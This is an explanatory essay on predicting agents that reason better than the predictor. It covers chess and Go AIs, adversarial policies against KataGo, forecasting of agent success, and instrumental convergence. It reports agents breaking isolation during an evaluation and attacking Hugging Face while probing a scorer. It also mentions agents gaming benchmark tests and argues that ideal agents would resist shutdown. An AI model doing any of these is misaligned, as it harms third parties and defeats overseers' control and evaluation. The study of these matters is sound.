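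The grandmasters' task was the last step of the intentional stance, although the researchers did not ask them to predict anything. The players looked for the best move in each position, and the researchers compared it with AlphaZero's. At first, these players, who are among the best in the world, matched AlphaZero only a quarter of the time. They would presumably do better in ordinary positions, because these were difficult enough that two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

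*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint about the same experiment, reports that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. In those cases, a shortlist of the moves they mentioned would have included AlphaZero's, even though an exact prediction would have been wrong.

Studying the solutions may not have caused the improvement. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set could have been easier. No comparison group took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves in general, but think this is less likely with top players, who look for hidden ideas all the time.

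That possibility matters less for prediction than for the claim that the grandmasters learned new chess concepts. A player who has learned only that AlphaZero tends to play quiet regrouping moves and long-term sacrifices still knows not to rule such moves out.

The conditions for learning were also unusually good. AlphaZero supplied the solutions, the researchers had selected ideas that a weaker program could learn, and the students were good enough to follow long lines of play without commentary. Even so, the students missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves in the second test. A beginner shown the same solutions would probably have learned much less.

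### Options that nobody listed

In chess and Go, the rules determine every available move, so a predictor can list them all even if she misjudges some of them. Outside games, there is usually no such list. Watson hadn't thought of Holmes's plan with the smoke bomb at all, let alone rejected it as a poor one.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when a predictor cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. Whether this is so depends on the domain as well as the agent. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing a powerful chess program. The novice can list the program's legal moves but can't imagine all the plans it might carry out with them. In the wider world, he can easily hold its possible strategies in mind, since he knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

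Any player that can only place noughts and crosses is containable at tic-tac-toe, because people can play that game perfectly too. But every game takes place in a larger world. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent, which a list of every possible board position would not include.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* links uncontainability to how "rich" a problem is. A problem is rich if an agent can keep finding better solutions by using more computing power. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because an agent can quickly explore every possible game. A problem is also not rich if it has one excellent solution that no one can feasibly find and all the others are equally good, because a better search brings the agent no closer to success. A predictor should therefore expect to miss options mainly in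 problems with many ways to do a little better, such as designing a machine or persuading a customer.

She can't measure her uncertainty about such problems as she did for chess, because she doesn't know how many options there are. She can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of" and base it on the agent's record. If five of an engineer's last twenty solutions were ones she had not considered, she might start at 25%. This keeps her from being overconfident about the options on her list, but she still doesn't know what else to prepare for.

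A longer list would not always help. *Strong uncontainability*, an article named after the more severe condition it describes, gives the example of someone in the tenth century trying to predict how people in the twentieth would cool their houses. He might suggest building in a cooler place or diverting a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning. Even if he somehow imagined the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, he would not expect it to work, because he would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure or how electricity can drive a compressor.

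The man from the tenth century makes both mistakes. He doesn't list the air conditioner, and he would discard it if someone added it to his list. Thinking harder about the blueprint wouldn't help much, because he lacks the facts that explain it. By Dennett's definition, the engineer who designs the air conditioner need not be more rational than he is, since she acts on better information. But a better reasoner can also discover facts that other people don't have, so a predictor who starts with the same information as the agent may soon know less.

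People who expect strong uncontainability from very capable agents often argue from this example. Arbital argues that if people in the tenth century had used their own understanding of the world to set an upper limit on twentieth-century technology, they would have set it far too low. On this argument, it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to have no such gaps in its knowledge. A separate argument is that some domains are visibly full of unknowns. The main example is human psychology, where people have often discovered surprising ways to influence one another.

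### What known laws still exclude

The same article sets out the reply that some domains are well understood. For example, chemists have measured chemical reactions very precisely and can explain them by the behavior of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but don't change the nucleus, which determines whether an atom is lead or gold.

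This rules out only one method of getting gold. Nuclear reactions can turn one element into another, and an agent could also buy gold. Someone who predicted that an agent would never get any gold, because it had only lead and chemicals, would again be relying on an incomplete list of ways to get it.

A second argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations in a universe so large and old. If faster-than-light travel to new places were possible, other civilisations should have been even more likely to reach Earth, which would make the puzzle harder. The absence of visitors is therefore some evidence that even the most capable agents cannot travel this way. The article acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because there may be no other civilisations, or they may have stayed at home for other reasons.

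The argument from the tenth century shows that a predictor should not treat her failure to think of a method as proof that none exists, but she can still rule some options out. Someone in the tenth century could have correctly predicted that people in the twentieth would still need to eat and drink. Modern physics also rests on much more precise measurements than any available then. A theory that replaces a well-tested one has to agree with the old measurements. Einstein's theory of relativity, for instance, gives almost the same predictions as Newton's theory for a thrown ball. New physics is therefore more likely to add options under untested conditions than to allow what physicists have ruled out under familiar ones.

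The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using physical law in this way to think about a future dominated by AI. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Nielsen accepts that predictions about such a future may be much less reliable than today's, but argues that people can at least work on ruling out some possibilities.

The predictor can use the physical stance to rule out options that the agent cannot carry out, whatever it chooses. She doesn't have to assume that the agent is rational or know what it wants, so this works no matter how much better the agent reasons than she does. When she uses the intentional stance, by contrast, she rules out options by predicting that the agent will not choose them.

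Physical law rules out some options but leaves a great many open. A bank manager can be sure that no thief will walk through a solid steel wall. But no comparable law limits what a thief might say to the guard, and if psychology is as rich as the argument for strong uncontainability suggests, she can't list everything he might try.

### Surprising options from agents that do not reason better

A better reasoner can find options that the predictor missed, but finding such an option does not show that an agent is the better reasoner. Beginners at chess often play moves so bad that no grandmaster would shortlist them. A program that drew its moves at random would also surprise the predictor regularly, even if it drew them from her own probabilities.

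A good, surprising move can come from the weaker player. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game against AlphaGo. Lee won that game and lost the other four. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things can be understood as a less competent program searching where people find it hard to look.

A more recent case involved far more capable systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, and that they were wrong about one of the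 checks they expected it to make. One of the investigators later published an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The agents' mistake about the scorer gave them a reason for the attack that they would not otherwise have had. An observer who knew how the scorer really worked could have overlooked the attack because it would have seemed pointless to her. To anticipate it, she would have had to know what the agents falsely believed as well as what they could do.

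## Predicting the outcome from a known goal

A predictor who can't tell what a better reasoner will do may still be able to predict the outcome. A beginner at chess can't guess most of Deep Blue's moves against her, but she can be almost certain that Deep Blue will win. Arbital calls this state Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge. When the predictor faces a sufficiently intelligent agent, she becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

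In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Kasparov playing a lesser chess grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the difference between their moves. He would predict either man's move by looking for the best one he could find, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of the result. It leads him to put more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. The prediction is vague because there are a vast number of such positions, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would still count against it.

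In the other example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at any given junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere in the city and took a completely different route. He doesn't have to know any of the streets, as long as he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

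### Why the better chooser can expect a better result

Suppose an agent has to choose one of several options, and V is the true value of each option, such as the chance of winning after a particular chess move. The agent knows these values. The predictor doesn't, so she has only an expected value E[V] for each option, which averages over the possibilities as she sees them. If she had to choose for herself, the best result she could expect would be the highest of these averages, max E[V]. The agent picks whichever option really is best, so the result she should expect for the agent is E[max V]. This is never lower than her own:

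E[max V] ≥ max E[V]

If the agent picks the option with the highest true value, the predictor should expect it to do at least as well as she would. The agent could choose the option that looks best to her, so in every case she considers possible, the agent's choice is worth at least as much as her favourite. The same therefore holds on average. She should expect the agent to do better than she would unless she is certain that no other option is better than her favourite.

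Suppose a chess player can make either a quiet pawn advance or a risky capture. The advance wins with probability 0.5. The capture wins with probability 0.9 in one case in ten and with probability 0.1 otherwise, and only the agent can work out which case this is. The predictor would therefore estimate the capture's probability of winning as 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so she would advance the pawn and win half the time.

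The agent plays the capture when it works, which is a tenth of the time, and advances the pawn otherwise. It wins with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. The predictor can calculate this without knowing whether the capture works.

With more risky captures available, the predictor becomes much less sure of the agent's move but much surer that it will win. Suppose there are ten, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of working. At least one works in about 65% of cases, so the agent wins with probability 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.76. The predictor, choosing for herself, would still win only half the time. With one capture, her uncertainty about the agent's move was about 0.5 bits, because she expected the pawn advance nine times out of ten. With ten, it is about 3.1 bits, because any of eleven moves might be best.

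### Two players with the same move probabilities

Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that predicting the outcome takes more than combining predictions of individual moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the predictor assigns a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. She therefore makes the same predictions about each program's next move, but she expects Deep Blue to play much better.

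The pawn advance and the capture show how this is possible. Suppose a random player picks the capture a tenth of the time, whether or not it works. It wins with probability 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.468, less than the 0.5 it would get by always advancing the pawn. The table compares this player with the agent that knows when the capture works.

| | Agent that knows | Random player |
|---|---|---|
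| Captures when the capture works | 10% | 1% |
| Captures when it does not work | 0% | 9% |
| Advances when the capture works | 0% | 9% |
| Advances when it does not work | 90% | 81% |
| Wins overall | 54% | 46.8% |

Both players capture 10% of the time and advance 90% of the time. But the agent captures only when capturing is a good idea, whereas the random player's choices don't depend on the position.

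If the predictor sees the agent make the capture, she should conclude that it works and raise her estimate of the agent's chance of winning to 0.9. If the random player makes the same move, she should lower her estimate of its chance to 0.18. Arbital draws the same contrast for whole games. An unlikely move by Deep Blue should make the predictor expect to do worse, because Deep Blue has probably seen something good that she missed. An unlikely move by RandomBlue should make her expect to win sooner.

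She can also learn about the moves the agent did not make. If it advances the pawn, she can take this as evidence that the capture would have failed, and lower her estimate of the capture's chance of winning from 0.18 to 0.1. She learns nothing about the capture from the random player's pawn advance.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that one can predict that a pinball will reach the hole at the bottom without being able to calculate its path, and asked whether that makes gravity a genius. Another commenter replied that someone who knew the probability of every bounce could prove from them that the ball will reach the bottom. But the probabilities of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win, since a player choosing moves at random could have the same probabilities.

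Arbital attributes the difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue to the predictor's lack of logical omniscience. This is right for chess, where a logically omniscient predictor could work out from the board whether the capture works. But the numbers would be the same if the capture's success depended on a hidden card that only the agent had seen, which logical omniscience would not reveal. The inequality therefore applies to agents that are better informed than the predictor as well as to agents that reason better.

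### What a track record can and cannot supply

So far we have simply assumed that the agent knows when the capture works. With real chess players, the evidence for such an assumption is mostly their past results, which the Elo rating system summarises in one number per player. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

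where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives about 0.99. A player who scores more than the formula predicts gains rating points, and one who scores less loses them.

Anyone can use this formula without knowing the rules of chess or what the players want, so it seems that confidence in Kasparov comes from his track record and the intentional stance adds nothing. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* makes part of this case by comparing Kasparov to a thermostat. If the commenter sets his thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because he doesn't know the weather or how many people will be there. He sees nothing mysterious in this, since every control system works that way. Similarly, he has almost no idea how Kasparov wins, but Kasparov's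 record shows that he can beat ordinary masters, and the commenter concludes, "Knowing that he can, we can predict that he will."

The objection is right that the predictor needs evidence of the agent's competence, and that ascribing a goal to the agent does not provide it, since beginners also want to win. To get that evidence, she has to see how the agent's moves turn out, not just which moves it makes, because a random player could make the same moves equally often.

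Some results are much stronger evidence than others. In our example, both players win half of the games in which they advance the pawn, so the results of those games don't help her tell the players apart. After the capture, the agent wins with probability 0.9 and the random player with probability 0.18. A win after a capture therefore multiplies by five the odds that she is watching the agent, and two multiply them by twenty-five. A loss after a capture divides the odds by about eight. So surprising moves that turn out well are the best evidence that someone sees more than the predictor does.

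The predictor can also learn about an agent from its design. Arbital points out that Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. But they could not tell from this whether it was better than Kasparov. They knew that it searched for wins in 1996 too, when it lost its first match against him.

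The goal matters when the situation changes in a way that the record does not cover. Suppose two chess masters play a variant in which the first player to lose all his pieces wins. Someone who knew only that they had rarely given pieces away would expect them to keep their pieces, while someone who knew the new goal would expect them to try to lose them. Similarly, if Yudkowsky's friend is driving him to the airport and hears that the airline has cancelled the flight, Yudkowsky can predict that the friend will probably turn round, even if every previous trip ended at the airport. The predictor needs the goal to know which result the agent will try to bring about, and the record to judge how likely the agent is to succeed.

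### Games that start with a piece missing

If the agent's choices make no difference to the result, choosing well gives it no advantage. In a fair lottery, a superintelligence's ticket is no more likely to win than anyone else's, though the superintelligence might pick unpopular numbers so as to share any prize with fewer people. A perfect player can also be in a position where every option is bad. In nim, a player who has to move from heaps of one, two and three will lose to a child who knows the binary rule, whatever move he makes, so both sides of the inequality are zero.

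Chess players can create a similar situation by giving odds, meaning the stronger player starts without one of his pieces. A program that starts a rook down should lose to a perfect opponent, so it has to rely on its opponent making mistakes. The inequality guarantees only that a predictor should expect the program to do at least as well as she would in its place, which may not be enough to win.

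Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero. Several people outside the main project have adapted versions of it to play with particular pieces missing. The table shows some of their results. Each player has a few minutes for the whole game in blitz, and an hour or more in classical chess.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
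| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Classical | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Blitz | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Classical | 22–9 |
| Queen for a knight | Felix Xie, 2026 | Blitz | 32–25 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Blitz | 14–20 |

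Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these programs on his home computers, reported the results against Benjamin and Caruana in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Caruana was then second in the official world rankings. Benjamin, also a grandmaster, did better than Caruana, at least partly because he had much more time to think. He won the first two games. After the first day, the team let Leela examine 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and it lost none of the remaining games. Kaufman acknowledges that this may be a coincidence.

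Nakamura, another of the world's best players, lost at knight odds, according to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025). He then played Leela at rook odds and was surprised to lose that match as well, Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test. The organisers paid prize money for wins and draws, and the players met in person, which ruled out help from a computer. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed. In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Nobody beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with an accuracy above 90%. However, the players were much weaker than Nakamura, with an average rating of 2166.

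From these results, Kaufman calculated that Leela had performed at a rating of 2321. His figure for the same handicap was 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, most of whom played three-minute games with two extra seconds per move. He therefore estimates that thinking time makes a difference of about 600 points. He thinks that, with enough time, a fair opponent for Leela would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. These are rough estimates by someone closely involved in the project. Many of the players in Jerusalem were young and may have been underrated.

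Giving up a queen for a knight is a much larger handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered to the first strong titled player to make a winning score over thirty consecutive blitz games. Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. At first, Leela scored over 86% against the strongest entrants, so Kaufman allowed them an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at this slower speed, and only Xiong made a winning score. Kaufman thinks the program would do noticeably worse with each minute added to the clock.

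Someone who judged Leela's chances by the material on the board would have got most of these results wrong, while someone who relied on its superhuman strength would have been wrong about Benjamin and Xiong. Predicting the winner requires comparing the handicap with the difference in skill, and the only good way to do that has been to play the games.

The odds matches also show that even in chess, the predictor can get the goal slightly wrong. When Leela is far behind, it often lets its opponent force an early draw by repeating moves, because it is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. Against a weak player, Leela could probably win by playing on. A predictor who assumed that Leela was playing only to win would expect too few draws. She needs to know how Leela values a draw, as well as knowing that it prefers winning to losing.

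### Weak spots in a superhuman program

A program may also be much better than people overall but worse in certain kinds of position. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to the internal settings of KataGo's neural network, but it could get the network's suggestions for any position and used them to plan its moves.

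Most Go programs plan by assuming that the opponent will choose moves as they would. The adversary could make better predictions by consulting a copy of its opponent, KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect, and the adversary captured the whole ring at once. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts also learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

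The adversary is a poor Go player that loses even to amateurs, yet KataGo scored less than 0.03 against it. Elo ratings cannot represent these results because they put all players on a single scale. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, so the Elo formula would give KataGo an expected score of almost 1 against the adversary.

A predictor watching one of these games would have been right about KataGo's goal and its superhuman skill at Go, but would have predicted the wrong winner. The inequality assumes that the agent knows the true value of its options, and in these positions KataGo did not. In the pawn example, an agent that wrongly believed the capture worked would capture and win only 10% of its games, while the predictor would advance the pawn and win half of hers. Such a mistake would matter little if the positions were rare, but an opponent who knows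 about them can steer towards them every time.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- The extra training protected KataGo well against the original adversary. But a new adversary won 91% of its games against the network from December 2023 with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. Another, using a larger ring, won 56% against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
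- The researchers also trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that each could learn from the other's improvements. KataGo learned to beat the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.
- Finally, they replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a different one, called a vision transformer. The resulting program played at a professional level, but was also vulnerable to attacks with rings.

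The defences helped, since 42% and 56% are well below 97%. But a predictor still should not be confident that KataGo will beat an opponent trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from learning by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that choose moves the way it does.

People find these positions easy to play correctly, so here the predictor may be the better reasoner, and Dennett's method of assuming perfect rationality and then revising downward works again. She can see how to save the ring and, if she knows about the weakness, can predict that KataGo won't save it.

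### Forecasting whether an AI model will succeed at a task

Researchers have begun to use a similar method to forecast whether an AI model will succeed at a task without forecasting what it will write. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, do this for AI agents that solve programming problems. They adapt item response theory, a method that test designers use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each agent has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty β, and the formula for the chance of success is

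P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the task in place of the opponent. A difference of 1 between ability and difficulty corresponds to about 174 Elo points and gives a 73% chance of success. The agent's ability is the sum of one number for its language model and another for its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. The researchers can therefore forecast results for new combinations of models and scaffolds they have already seen separately.

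Researchers have forecast whether agents will succeed at a new task by estimating its difficulty from the problem statement, the existing code, the tests that a solution has to pass, and a reference solution. These forecasts were significantly better than using each agent's average success rate. But some of the information they rely on is available only because someone has already solved the task, so the forecaster isn't necessarily in the position of a beginner facing Deep Blue.

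In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) try to estimate a task's difficulty without running any agents on it. They give a language model a description of the task and have it write out its reasoning. They then measure how uncertain other models are about each successive word of that reasoning, and combine this with other features of the task. Their data cover 497 combinations of models and scaffolds, and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems).

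A test of the method compared its ranking of tasks by difficulty with the ranking based on agents' actual results. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 when the method had learned from other tasks in the same benchmarks, but only 0.23 for benchmarks that were new to it.

Krsteski and Meyer also show why such forecasts can look better than they are. Researchers often score them by the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On their data, a method that treated every task as equally difficult scored 0.715, because it still used the differences in ability between agents. Using the average difficulty of each benchmark raised the score to 0.806, although this doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Using difficulties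 estimated from the agents' actual results raised it to 0.937.

A single agent's average success rate does not help predict which tasks it will solve. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes this point and instead predicts success from the demands of each question. Systems that warn when an agent is about to fail have a similar problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that such a warning may reflect only the difficulty of the task, not anything that has gone wrong in the current attempt. Separating the two requires running the same agent on the same task repeatedly.

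These methods take the goal from the benchmark's scoring rule and assume that the agent will try to satisfy it. They can have the same difficulties as predictions about games. Krsteski and Meyer note that a task may seem hard because the environment makes it impossible, in which case a more capable agent will do no better, and that agents near the limit of their ability may exploit shortcuts. A forecaster could then correctly predict that an agent will pass the test but wrongly expect it to do the intended task.

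### The argument applied to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. People often ask them exactly how it would do this. They reply that someone playing a strong chess program can't say how it will beat him, but can be confident that it will.

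The comparison with a chess program is a good reply to the objection that the prediction must be wrong because it lacks details. Someone who could list all the winning moves in advance would not need to fear the program. But the comparison depends on its assumptions. People would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies, which might be a decisive handicap for a superintelligence or one it could overcome, as a strong chess program can overcome a missing knight in blitz. A system that was better than people at most things might also have weaknesses like KataGo's, though nobody could count on finding them in time.

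A more basic objection is that the argument needs a known goal. In chess, the predictor knows the opponent's goal because the rules define winning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't reliably choose the goals that an AI system acquires in training, and that those goals will probably be strange and unintended. If so, a predictor who knows only that the system is very capable can expect it to achieve its goals but can't predict what the outcome will be, just as a passenger with an excellent driver can't predict where he will arrive if he hasn't been told the destination.

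Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a further premise to predict extinction. They argue that almost any goal would give a superintelligence reason to take control of energy and materials that people need to live. If they are right, the predictor doesn't have to know the superintelligence's final goal to predict that it will seek these resources.

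## Predicting means from instrumental reasoning

If a traveller loses her wallet, anyone can predict that she will try to get some money. The predictor needn't know whether she needs it for a hotel, a meal or a train ticket, because all of these cost money. Similarly, a beginner who can't follow any of Deep Blue's plans can expect it to keep its king safe, since nearly every plan for winning at chess depends on that.

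A predictor can sometimes predict which means an agent will use without knowing the agent's full plan, and in some cases without knowing its goal either.

### Why more options are usually better

Adding an option to a list can't make the best item on the list any worse. Suppose someone has three job offers, and the best is worth 7 to her. If a fourth offer is worth 5, she can turn it down and still have 7. If it is worth 9, she is better off. In symbols, if every option in set A is also in set B, and V is the value of an option to the agent, then

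max V over B ≥ max V over A

An agent that chooses well therefore has a reason to keep its options and gain new ones, whatever it wants. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) explains several familiar means this way. An agent that survives can still get roughly the same result as being destroyed by doing nothing. An agent that receives free information can ignore it. An agent with extra money or energy can do many things more effectively, and it can also leave the extra unused. Tarsney acknowledges that these descriptions are idealised.

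In practice, gaining new options often has drawbacks. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. He adds that choosing among more options takes longer, and that having more options than other people can make them resentful.

Extra options can also harm an agent because of how other people respond to them. A robber has a reason to threaten a shop assistant who can open the safe, but not one who can't. Some shops therefore use safes with time locks, which the staff can't open on demand. A similar problem arises when an agent can't trust its own later choices. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would otherwise steer towards the Sirens.

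### How a firm responds to a higher price

A predictor who knows that an agent will keep its options open still knows little about which option it will take. But if she also knows its goal and has seen one of its choices, she can sometimes predict the direction of the next change. Economists have a standard example of this.

Suppose a workshop makes 40 chairs a week, along with other furniture, and earns a total profit of $2,000. The price of chairs then rises by $10, and no other price changes. If the workshop carries on as before, its profit rises to $2,400. A plan with only 30 chairs would have earned at most $2,000 at the old prices, or the workshop would have chosen it already. The higher price adds $300, so that plan now earns at most $2,300, which is less than the workshop earns by carrying on. The same reasoning applies to any plan with fewer than 40 chairs.

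The general proof is short. Let y be a list of everything the firm produces, with the things it uses up, such as wood and labour, counted as negative amounts. Let p be the list of prices. The firm's profit is then p·y, the sum of each amount times its price. Suppose the firm chooses y at prices p and y′ at prices p′. Each choice was the best available at its own prices, so

p·y ≥ p·y′ and p′·y′ ≥ p′·y

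It follows that p·(y′ − y) is at most zero and p′·(y′ − y) is at least zero. Subtracting the first from the second gives

(p′ − p)·(y′ − y) ≥ 0

If only one price has changed, every other term is zero, so the change in that price multiplied by the change in that output can't be negative. The firm therefore won't cut its output of a good if only that good's price rises. By the same rule, it won't use more labour if only wages rise.

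The predictor doesn't need to know anything about the firm's machines or methods, or be able to run the business herself. But she can predict only the direction of the change, and the change may be zero. She also has to assume that the firm maximises profit, that it can't influence the prices, and that it has the same plans available both times.

The last assumption is the hardest to rely on when the firm's managers reason better than she does. Suppose they discover a way to make very profitable desks from the same wood. They may then stop making chairs, even though the price of chairs has gone up. Better reasoners are likely to make more discoveries, and each discovery adds to the plans a firm can carry out.

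In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that if several agents far more capable than people compete, some of their behaviour should be predictable from "considerations of economic rationality".

### Means that suit many goals

The prediction about the firm depends on knowing that it wants profit. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argue that some means are predictable even when the goal is unknown, because agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same means. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's thinking, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

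Suppose one agent wants to make paperclips and another wants to calculate the digits of π. Either will probably make less progress on its original goal if someone destroys it or gives it a new one, and both can use energy and better machines. A predictor who doesn't know which agent she is dealing with can therefore expect it to avoid being destroyed and to look for energy.

Bostrom has particular reason to want predictions that don't depend on an agent's goal, because he holds that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If so, a predictor can't infer what an agent wants from how intelligent it is.

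Yampolskiy states the claim in its strongest form, that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, but this has exceptions. An agent whose only goal is to destroy itself has no reason to survive if it can do so at once. Gallow also imagines a superintelligence that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk.

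Bostrom's version allows for such cases, because he claims only that the means are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. It is hard to say how wide these ranges are, and "useful" also needs defining. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the claim needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, such as raising the probability of achieving it.

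### Two doors and four rooms

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. The first leads to room A, where the agent will stay forever. Behind the second, it can choose between rooms B, C and D, and it will then stay there forever. The predictor knows the layout and knows that the agent will go to the room it likes best, but she doesn't know how it ranks the rooms.

There are 24 possible rankings of four rooms. Room A comes first in six of them, and one of the other three rooms comes first in the remaining 18. If every ranking is equally likely, the agent has a three-quarters chance of going through the second door.

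Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They represent the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. For any assignment of rewards, they compare all the ways of rearranging those rewards among the states. For instance, if the four rooms have rewards of 10, 7, 3 and 1, 18 of the 24 arrangements put the 10 behind the second door.

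The proof pairs each goal that favours the first door with one that favours the second. If a goal favours the first door, A has the highest reward, so swapping the rewards of A and B produces a goal that favours the second door. Different goals have different partners, so whatever the original rewards were, the goals that favour the first door cannot outnumber those that favour the second.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the states where it ends up matter. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends in one final state, but if he stays alive, he can settle into thousands of patterns of movement. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's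 real scoring system.

Switching off an AI system likewise puts it in a single state that it can't leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this ideal kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

They define the power an agent has in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the expected reward is 1/2 for room A and 3/4 for the best of the other three. The second door therefore gives the agent more power, and it is also the better choice for most goals.

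These two measures can disagree. Suppose a traveller can reach any of three towns from a railway station but only two of them from a bus stop, and the bus gets to those two slightly sooner. With random rewards, the station gives her more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But if each town is equally likely to be the one she prefers, she should go to the station only a third of the time, so a predictor who always expected her to choose the more powerful position would be wrong two times out of three. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment with the same figures.

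### Whether counting goals is a good guide

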